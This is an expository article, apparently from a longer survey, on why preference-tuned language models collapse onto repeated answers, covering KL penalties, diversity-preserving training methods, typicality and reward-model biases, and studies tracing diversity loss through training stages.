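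Training makes the imbalance between correct answers more visible, even if their ratio stays the same. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 15% of the time, another 1% of the time and wrong answers the other 84%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio, the correct answers end up at 94% and 6%. Both are more common than before, but users who once saw many different replies now nearly always see the same one.

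*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. But one in 640 million is also above zero, and a user who asks for a joke would almost certainly never see an answer that rare.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the equal-score case and found more narrowing than the formula predicts. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. A reply scored 1 if it was in the required format and 0 otherwise, so all valid replies scored the same. According to the formula, training should not change the mix of names among them.

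Before training, 46% of the replies were valid, and they contained about 1,390 different first names. After DPO on answers the model generated during training, almost all the replies were valid, but they contained only about 1,160 different names. If the mix of names had stayed the same, more than twice as many valid replies should have contained more names. The researchers trained on only this prompt, which probably made the narrowing worse than it would be in ordinary training.

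Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible explanation in the path that training takes. They study a simplified model that adjusts its probabilities step by step to raise its average score, without a KL penalty. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

`d/dt log( p_A / p_B ) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B`

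where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its score exceeds the current average. Suppose a model tells joke A 40% of the time, joke B 20% of the time and gives a useless reply 40% of the time. Both jokes score 1 and the useless reply scores 0, so the average is 0.6 and both jokes have an advantage of 0.4. The push on A is 0.16 and the push on B only 0.08, because the model tells A more often. A's lead grows although people like the two jokes equally, and the larger lead increases the next push.

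Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is inevitable is too strong for ties. If the model gives only the two equally good jokes, both advantages are zero and the equation predicts no movement. The push also weakens as the useless replies disappear. A KL penalty changes the end point, because the optimum again keeps the reference model's ratio. With a weak penalty and a limited number of steps, however, training may stop while the more common answer still has a larger share than the formula gives.

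A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, describes a related problem for unequal scores. A model chooses between talking about a wedding, which scores 1, and a party, which scores 0.5. When it chooses the party, its estimate of the expected score falls. The next wedding then scores above that estimate, so training makes the wedding more likely again. In the post's example, the wedding's probability rises from 73% to 88% between the first and fourth attempts. Without a penalty, this continues until the model almost never mentions a party.

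### Matching the annotators' split

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty under which the best-scoring model matches the reward model's preferences exactly, a property they call preference matching. They proved that, apart from constants that make no difference, the only such penalty is the logarithm of the tuned model's probability for each answer. Using it amounts to rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its answers, with a fixed weight of 1. The penalty doesn't involve the reference model, so the two jokes get 60% and 40% whichever one that model favoured. The researchers want preference matching only for prompts that depend on opinion or taste, not for those with one correct answer.

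Removing the reference model also removes what kept the text readable. The number of possible token sequences is enormous and almost all of them are gibberish, but the reward model scores each one, and preference matching then gives each one some probability. This raises perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was about 7 after standard training and 2,344 after preference matching. For Llama-2-7B the rise was much smaller, from 5.5 to 7.2.

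The researchers therefore built a conditional version, which applies the entropy reward only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model and pulls all others towards the reference model. With β = 1, this reduced the mismatch between Llama-2-7B's choices and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, close to the highest average in any of their runs.

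The conditional version reproduced preferences between pairs of answers better, but its answers were less varied. Their entropy, which Xiao and colleagues use to measure diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. When the researchers used a smaller β, they also divided the scores by it before matching, so a perfect match at β = 0.1 would reproduce the sharpened split of 98 to 2.

### Rewarding variety separately

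Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards entropy, and the other penalises answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Standard training gives both parts the weight β. Soft preference learning gives entropy its own weight, α, and the optimum becomes

`π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α)`

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, joke A gets 98% at α = 0.1 (the standard method), 88% at α = 0.2 and 60% at α = 1. If the reference model favours joke B nine to one, A still gets 55% at α = 1, because the method also weakens the reference model's influence.

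The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers. Raising the usual temperature makes the choice of each token more random, and the errors accumulate. Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. A model trained with DPO named the doctor Amelia in both examples. At a temperature of 1.4, one story turned into fragments of code and stray names. With α/β = 2, the doctors were Alanna and Emma, and the stories stayed readable, although one introduced a brother without explanation.

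For a larger test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's comparisons and paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat every other sampling method they tried. Quality still fell as α grew. The best results came with α between β and 1, below the value that would reproduce people's preferences in proportion.

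On mathematics problems, where only a correct answer counts, the benefit of soft preference learning depended on difficulty. It beat DPO by 10% when the model had 128 attempts at each hard grade-school problem. On easy and medium problems DPO did best, and more varied models were less accurate on their first attempt. Trying different methods should help when the most likely one fails and hurt when it would have worked.

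### Treating good answers as equals

GX-Chen and colleagues change the scores instead of the penalty. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation, sets a threshold above which an answer counts as good. It picks as an anchor the good answer that has the highest probability under the reference model, then adjusts the scores of the other good answers so that the formula gives them the same probability as the anchor. Answers below the threshold keep their original scores.

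If both coffee jokes count as good, the tuned model should tell each half the time, regardless of the votes and of which joke the reference model favoured. That suits a case where nearly everybody accepts both jokes. But when there is no test of correctness, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) sets the threshold for a good answer at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch, so a good joke can fall below it because the other answers scored higher. The paper's project page reports more diversity in language models and in models that design molecules, with no loss in quality.

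Lanchantin and colleagues change DPO's training pairs but keep its objective. Ordinary DPO on a reward model's scores trains the model to prefer the best answer to the worst. Diverse preference optimisation samples a pool of answers and trains the model to prefer the most unusual of those scoring near the top to the most common of those scoring near the bottom. Developers set the width of both groups as a percentage of the range of scores. Wider groups allow more unusual answers but also lower quality.

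On the invented people, where every valid reply had the same score, the method produced an average of 54% distinct names, cities and occupations, compared with 9% after DPO, and 99.8% of its replies were valid. When the task was to list five words for a story with a given title, a width of 30% made the lists 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and lowered the reward model's score by 6.4%.

The gain was smaller for whole stories. The researchers gave each model's word lists to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 one-paragraph stories per title:

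| Source of the word lists | Distinct words across the stories | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| Diverse preference optimisation, width 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| Diverse preference optimisation, width 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| Diverse preference optimisation, width 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At a width of 10%, the stories had 4% more distinct words than DPO's and scored nearly the same. At 50%, they had 30% more distinct words but scored lower than stories from the model without further training. The same reward model selected the training pairs and scored the stories, and no people rated them, so it is unclear whether readers would have noticed the drop in quality or enjoyed the variety.

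### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage that common answers have during training by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, a method called inverse probability scaling. A joke the model tells twice as often then gets half the reward each time. In practice, they estimate the probability from how often each outcome appears in a group of samples. In their simplified model, the probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards if no reward is negative.

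In tests on grids with several equally good end points, standard training concentrated on one of them, while inverse probability scaling reached them all. The new method reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003 on a two-dimensional grid and from 0.00052 to 0.00037 on a four-dimensional one. The researchers also report less collapse on reasoning problems and molecule design, with performance equal to or better than the standard method's.

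These tasks have rewards with a meaningful zero. In a preference reward model, zero is only a convention, but moving it changes the proportions this method aims for. If the jokes score 0.41 and 0, joke A gets every answer. If they score 1.41 and 1, it gets 58%, and if they score 10.41 and 10, it gets 51%. A developer would have to choose where to put zero, and so in effect decide how good an answer must be to get any probability.

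Applying the method to open-ended text also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. If every story in a group has different wording, each one appears once and the method multiplies all their rewards by the same number, so the correction has no effect. To spread probability over different kinds of story, developers would first have to sort the stories into kinds.

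## What tips the score when several answers are equally good

When the KL penalty is weak, training can make a model almost always give the answer with a slightly higher score. If two answers are equally good, the difference in their scores must come from something other than quality. Annotators may share a taste that has little to do with usefulness, and a reward model may develop its own biases while it learns to predict their choices.

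### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, is common among annotators. They draw on psychology, which finds that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to take text that is easy to process as truer and better. To measure how typical an answer is, they use its probability under a pretrained model, because such a model has learned what text usually looks like. Their formula for the score is

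`r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y) + ε`

- r_true(y) is how useful answer y really is.
- π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model, for which they take the pretrained model.
- α is the strength of the typicality bias. At zero, familiarity doesn't affect the score.
- ε is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer.

The previous section gave the best distribution under a KL penalty as the reference probability times e^(r(y)/β). The typicality term contributes e^((α/β) × log π_ref(y)) to this, which is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the reference probability already in the formula gives

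`π*(y) = π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β) / Z,  where γ = 1 + α/β`

The noise term cancels because it multiplies every answer's probability by the same number.

Suppose two jokes are equally useful, joke A is twice as probable as joke B under the reference model, and β is 0.1. If α is 0, γ is 1 and the tuned model tells joke A 67% of the time, as the reference model would. If α is 0.1, γ is 2, the two-to-one ratio becomes four to one, and A's share rises to 80%. With the same α of 0.1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, γ is 6 and A's share is 98%.

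A bias this small would be hard to see in the votes. With α at 0.1, joke A scores 0.07 higher than joke B, so annotators would choose joke A about 52% of the time.

When two answers have the same score, a KL penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. Zhang and colleagues argue that equally useful answers often get different scores because annotators reward the more typical one. Training then raises the probability of the answer that was already more likely under the reference model.

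Typicality bias can't be the only cause of mode collapse, though Zhang and colleagues call it a fundamental one. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment with invented people, no annotator was involved and every valid reply got the same score, yet the names became less varied. A weak penalty would also magnify a sixty-to-forty preference for the less typical of two jokes. Typicality bias mainly helps determine which answer scores higher, and β determines how strongly the model then favours that answer.

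Using a single exponent γ is only valid if the reference model and the pretrained model are the same. They differed in InstructGPT, whose reference model had been trained further on demonstrations. When they differ, the reference model's probabilities keep an exponent of 1 and the pretrained model's probabilities have a separate exponent of α/β. The sharpening still occurs as long as both models favour the same answers.

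### The evidence from HelpSteer

To test whether annotators have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether a pretrained model assigned a higher probability to the answer rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

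An answer that was one standard deviation more likely than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being the more helpful one. It would win 59 or 60 times in 100, about the same as joke A's lead among the coffee jokes. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

Matching answers on correctness rules out the explanation that likelier answers win because they contain fewer mistakes, but correct answers can still differ in usefulness. Of two accurate explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the likelier one may also be better organised, closer to what the user asked, and free of clumsy sentences. An annotator who prefers it for those reasons has chosen the better answer, but the regression would count that choice as typicality bias. The researchers also didn't control for length. If people preferred longer answers,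 and longer answers had a higher average likelihood, part of the estimated bias would be a preference for length.

The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly for γ. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but according to the paper's appendix, the regression used the average log-probability per token, which is much smaller in magnitude.

For two answers of the same length, the conversion is to divide by the number of tokens. A 15-token joke has an α of 0.57 / 15, or about 0.04, for the whole joke. Here is what that does to the example of the two jokes, with β at 0.1:

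| How α enters the formula | α | γ | Share of joke A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| HelpSteer estimate, converted for a 15-token joke | 0.038 | 1.4 | 72% |
| HelpSteer estimate, used without converting | 0.57 | 6.7 | 99% |

For an answer of 100 tokens, the converted γ is only about 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.29 at β = 0.02. The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show that typicality bias sharpens long answers much.

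In a broader check in the appendix, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and measured how often five pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The rates ran from 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. They were lowest, at 52% to 56%, for the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer test, because the researchers didn't hold quality fixed, and good answers are probably more probable than bad ones on average. One of the four datasets contains GPT-4's judgements rather than people's, and the rates there were 58% to 60%, so the lean toward more probable answers is not unique to human annotators.

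### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If training concentrates a model on the most typical reply to each request, changing the request should change the reply. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list, usually of five different jokes. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The user or a program can then pick one at random or according to the stated probabilities.

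There is a proof that a tuned model can recover the reference model's distribution by replying with a list of every possible answer and its correct probability. The proof assumes that the tuned model always gives the same reply to a given request. It establishes that such a reply could exist, but only experiments can test whether real models write accurate probabilities.

In the experiments, a range of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others continued poems, wrote stories and told jokes. The researchers collected 30 replies to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 100 is the maximum:

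| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Variety was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with the ordinary request. Quality, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by between one and three points on a 100-point scale. Larger models gained more variety than smaller ones and lost less quality. Factual accuracy and the rate at which models refused harmful requests hardly changed.

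Most of the gain from verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of answers with probabilities, came from asking for a list. For jokes, the list alone accounted for about nine tenths of the gain. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state, ordinary requests produced 10% of the correct answers on average, lists 64%, and lists with probabilities 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and verbalized sampling 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

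The probabilities made more difference in human ratings. Zhang and colleagues had people compare pairs of replies and rate them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the average rose from 1.83 for the ordinary request to 2.93 for a list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For stories, the list made little difference (2.74 and 2.76), but adding probabilities raised the average to 3.06. Only one model wrote the replies for each task, so the difference may not hold for other models.

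### Lost or only hidden

These results show that the model could still write the other jokes after training, and that a change of wording was enough to bring them out. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar contrast for travel destinations. When the researchers repeatedly asked a model to name one destination, it nearly always named the same place. When they asked once for a distribution, it gave 34 or 35 destinations, with about as much variety as 16 to 19 equally likely ones.

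Verbalized sampling recovered only part of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues applied the same measure of variety in meaning to the Tülu 3 models, which have published versions from each stage of training. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 22.5. After preference training with DPO, it scored 5.3 on ordinary requests and about 15 with verbalized sampling, two thirds of the original score. On that measure, most of the variety missing from ordinary answers was still in the model.

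A high diversity score doesn't show that a model has recovered its pretrained distribution, because five jokes can differ from each other without being the ones the pretrained model would have told. The researchers tried to test this directly by asking models to name US states and comparing the results with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the web text was 0.54 when it named one state at a time, 0.44 when it wrote a list and 0.14 when it stated probabilities. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet were 0.76, 0.44 and 0.15.

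The researchers call this a proof of concept on a toy task, and the result may have another explanation. The model may have learned that people mention California more often than Vermont, just as it learned their capitals, and written down numbers to match. Those numbers would reflect how often people mention each state, which may differ from the model's own chances of giving each answer. The coffee example also suggests this, since the list of five jokes left out the one the model always told.

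### Do tuned models acquire the same taste?

If preference data rewards typical text, training on it might change a model's judgement as well as its writing. This matters because language models now supply many of the comparisons that other models learn from. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested the idea in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both have published versions from before and after each stage of training, so the researchers could track how the same model changed as a writer and as a judge.

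Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure predictability, the researchers used the other family's pretrained model to calculate how surprising each token in every story was. Compared with the stories of their own pretrained models, the tuned OLMo-2 models' stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising and the tuned Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising.

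Almost all of this change came when the models learned from demonstrations. After DPO, the stories were slightly more surprising to the outside model than before it, which counts somewhat against the idea that preference data pushes writing towards typical text, at least in these two families. The drift did continue by another measure, since stories written after DPO were less surprising to each family's final model than those written before it. Preference training seems to have moved the writing towards a style particular to each family, which would not make it more predictable to an outside pretrained model.

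Each version read 200 pairs of stories from the other family and chose the better story in each pair. The researchers held length fixed and measured how much a story's predictability raised its chance of winning. By the best estimates, no tuned judge's preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the true growth could be larger, with an upper limit of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

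If the HelpSteer estimate applied to these stories, the more predictable story in an average pair would win about 56% of the time, 6 points above an even split. Training moved the judges less than half that far even at the upper limit, and hardly at all by the best estimates.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues estimated people's taste, which a reward model would learn from their choices. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether models judged differently after being trained to write, and did not study a reward model. Their result counts against the worry that preference training by itself gives a model a taste for predictable text, but annotators could still have that taste.

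One limitation affects the direction of the judges' preference. Each pair set a story from one stage of training against a story from another, and later stages wrote more predictable stories, so a preference for predictable writing looks the same as a preference for better-trained writers. The researchers tried to build cleaner pairs, with one Zephyr model writing stories of similar quality that differed only in predictability. They couldn't do it reliably:

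- They told the model to write a response with a probability under 10%. Its stories came out no less predictable than usual.
- They raised the sampling temperature, which made the stories much less predictable but also broke some of them. In one, a river that "hasn't existed for centuries" is also missing from a map that shows it.
- They looked for natural differences among ordinary stories. The gap was smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories they read had serious breaks in logic.

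The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six. Eight pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they illustrate the objection to the HelpSteer test, which is that preferring typical text can be good judgement when less typical text is more often broken.

The instruction to write something improbable resembles one of Zhang and colleagues' methods, which asks for five answers with probabilities below a threshold. They found that lower thresholds gave more variety with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction had no effect on Zephyr, perhaps because Zephyr is a much smaller model and wrote one story at a time.

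Training did change the judges in other ways. When asked which story was "more creative", both pretrained models preferred a story to the same words in random order, but all the tuned judges failed this basic test. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Tuned judges in both families also favoured longer stories more strongly when asked about creativity. When asked which story was better, the Zephyr judges leaned further towards long stories and the OLMo-2 judges further towards short ones.

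### What reward models add

Length and other surface features also affect reward models' scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five of these features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each one, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to have more of that feature while keeping the rest the same. For instance, an answer about exercise and healthy blood pressure became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then compared four reward models' scores for each original and its rewrite with the majority choice of three people.

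The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, worse than chance. Having more of a feature correlated with winning under a strong reward model (+0.36 on average) and slightly with losing among people (-0.12).

Reward models and people disagreed least about list formatting, at about 15%. Reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people mostly did too, so a tuned model that answers everything in bullet points may be following a preference that annotators share. Reward models also favoured flattery no more strongly than people did. They preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time, more often than people did.

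The researchers looked for the source of these leanings in the four reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred slightly more often than not (54.4%), possibly because the answers with jargon were often better informed. A reward model that treats jargon as a sign of quality will predict these preferences fairly well, but it will also reward jargon that adds nothing, which the people in the experiment could recognize and disliked.

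Fitting the reward model seems to add some favouritism beyond what the annotators' votes justify. How much is less certain, because the people who judged the rewritten pairs did not supply the training data, and Zhang and colleagues class that data collection as a hybrid of annotation sources. Some of the preference for jargon could therefore come from models that supplied labels, before any reward model was fitted. Taking the majority of three votes also hides pairs on which people were divided, and disagreement with the majority on those pairs is weak evidence of favouritism.

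Retraining reward models on examples in which the jargon-filled or padded answer loses reduced average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement over formatting rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the retraining pushed the models away from lists that people liked.

Newer reward models show the same risk of overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised long answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Accuracy also dropped by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with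 words such as "I'm not entirely sure". A reward model with this bias would favour the more confident of two equally correct answers.

Fein and colleagues found another bias resembling typicality bias. They scored 4,800 answers with five reward models and measured how probable each answer was under ten language models. Every reward model gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that was more probable under one language model than under the others. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Because the measure compares language models with each other, it detects a preference for one model's style but not for text that is typical of all of them. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes Zhang and colleagues' claim.

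The pretrained model on which developers build a reward model may partly determine which of several equally good answers scores highest. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten openly available reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, or connection with others. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical. Such a bias could help explain why two reward models from one developer ranked different words first in the earlier study of one-word answers.

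A reward model's bias towards a surface feature, such as length, narrows the tuned model's answers more than random error of the same size. If the reward model's errors vary randomly from request to request, the tuned model still settles on one answer to each, but some of those answers are long and others short. If the reward model always adds a little for length, the tuned model settles on the long answer every time, so its replies to different requests become alike as well.

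Correcting for one feature may not remove the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several features loosely related to quality, and that suppressing one shifts training towards the others. It cites work showing that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. If a developer cancels that preference, two equally good lists of career ideas may still get different scores because one sounds more confident.

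## Whether tuned models repeat one answer, and what causes it

If small score gaps and a weak KL penalty cause mode collapse, models trained against a reward model should repeat themselves more than models trained without one. In 2022, outsiders could not easily make that comparison for OpenAI's models, because the company did not say clearly how it had trained them.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

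*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by a researcher who writes as janus, compared davinci, OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Janus asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, where a model samples from its own probabilities unchanged. Text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same words each time that there is no one answer and that people must decide for themselves. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Janus then rewrote parts of the reply and let the model continue, and it usually came back to the same ending. When janus added a remark about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model repeated the ending word for word.

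Other tests gave similar results:

- Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Over a range of similar prompts, it gave its favourite number a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.
- Janus had the model continue a story, in the style of an internet forum, about a lawyer whom a Google chatbot had hired. The narrator kept walking out soon after the story began.
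- Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the reply about bugs. At 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, but until then it was still heading for the usual reply.

Janus blamed RLHF, including in the post's original title. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 reply also from the AI safety company Conjecture, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

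In the reply's tests, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not favour 97. The reply also measured how evenly three models spread their probability over the numbers, using two of janus's prompts and two new ones that imitated a computer printing a random number. The pretrained model, code-davinci-002, did not consistently spread its probability more evenly than the tuned models. Text-davinci-002 concentrated its probability on a few numbers when given the two janus prompts.

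The lawyer story also looked like weaker evidence. When davinci continued it ten times, somebody left in six of the continuations, and three other continuations got stuck repeating themselves. But the reply's test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's likeliest tokens even likelier. A 60-to-40 choice between two tokens becomes about 79 to 21 at that setting, so the test doesn't show how often davinci would end the story with somebody leaving at temperature 1.

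The reply argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF's KL penalty should keep the spread of a model's answers close to that of its reference model, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. This holds only if the model stays close to the reference model, and a penalty as weak as InstructGPT's allows it to move a long way. The reply concedes that its mathematical bound may be too loose to matter in practice. It also acknowledges, as evidence against its position, that RLHF made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, as OpenAI's technical report showed, and that a summariser OpenAI had trained too hard against a reward model became less varied. Janus reports that nearly all of that summariser's outputs followed one template, including the misspelling "postponees".

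A commenter on the reply had the opposite experience with poetry. Text-davinci-002 readily varied the topics and forms of Japanese verse, while text-davinci-003 wrote only sentimental poems that read like greeting cards. The commenter suggested that the reply had measured the wrong thing. A model can have many possible next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, makes the same distinction and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next tokens and of whole outputs.

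Text-davinci-002 shows that a model can repeat itself without RLHF. Human preferences may still have played a part, because choosing only highly rated samples also applies them. If several people rate the two coffee jokes and only the higher-rated one becomes a demonstration, joke B will usually be excluded before any reward model scores it.

### When "there is no one answer" is the one answer

InstructGPT's tendency, described earlier, to reply that a question had no single answer when it had one is a milder form of the reply about bugs. OpenAI's researchers think this came partly from telling annotators to reward humility. If so, annotators preferred replies that hedged, and the reward model learned to score hedging highly.

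Janus had first considered a similar explanation for the bugs reply, that the model had learned an inclusive way of answering controversial questions and "are bugs real?" looked like one. Janus dropped this explanation because it could not account for the lawyer story. It may still be right about the bugs reply, since OpenAI said it had trained these models on the same human feedback data as InstructGPT. Neither post tested this.

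A model that answers every question with a list of views is still repeating itself, even though each reply contains variety. These replies may win comparisons for the same reason that joke B did in the three-joke example. Few people like a list of views best and few like it least, so it wins many of its comparisons. A summary of the main positions may be a good reply to a question about assisted dying, but it is less useful to someone who wants the strongest case for one side, and it misleads someone who asks whether bugs exist.

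Metaphors show the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 replies containing metaphors about time, of which 132 listed several metaphors. Most of these lists came from five models. The replies look more varied when every listed metaphor is counted than when each model has to choose one.

### Tracing the loss through the stages of training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison of a language model before and after RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained that model against a reward model with a KL penalty of 0.05. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs differed in wording, meaning and logical content. The RLHF model's outputs to the same input varied substantially less than the fine-tuned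 model's, and by some measures its outputs to different inputs were also more alike. It did better on unfamiliar inputs, though.

The baseline model had already been trained on demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety the demonstrations had removed. The result also depended on the task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that Kirk and colleagues found less variety in summaries after RLHF but no meaningful difference in instruction following. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models trained on demonstrations written by text-davinci-003, so the fine-tuned model's answers may already have had little variety before RLHF.

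Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the pretrained model. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a version after every stage of training, along with the training data. They compared three lines of 7-billion-parameter models:

- Think models reason step by step before they answer. They learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations written by two other models.
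- Instruct models start from the fine-tuned Think model and then learn from about 2.2 million answers that come from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models skip demonstrations and preference data. They go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

Think and Instruct models then go through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety:

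| Line | Demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed nearly six times as much variety from the Instruct line as from the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to how much variety remained after training on demonstrations. Demonstrations from two teachers had already narrowed the Think models, so DPO had little more to remove. Demonstrations from a wider range of sources restored some variety to the Instruct models, and DPO then removed much of it. Both lines ended up with about a third of the pretrained model's variety.

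Switching off the Think models' step-by-step reasoning lowered their accuracy but did not restore the lost variety. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety, partly because training had changed them less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think model, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time.

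Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because the pretrained model solved only 56% of those mathematics problems and many of its varied answers were wrong. To separate the removal of errors from real narrowing, the researchers also measured variety among correct answers only. By this measure, 83% of the loss remained on a test of instruction following, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another, where almost all the lost variety had come from wrong programs.

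Stories have no correct answer, so this check doesn't work for them. The judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But 16 stories from the pretrained model amounted to about seven distinct ones, while 16 from either tuned model amounted to fewer than three. The Think model's stories became more varied in wording even as their content converged, which supports the commenter's point about measuring next words. The Think line lost even more variety, 78%, on PRISM, which includes conversations about values.

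Karouzos and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters and sampled every answer at a temperature of 0.6. They measured how much the answers varied but did not check which points of view had disappeared.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

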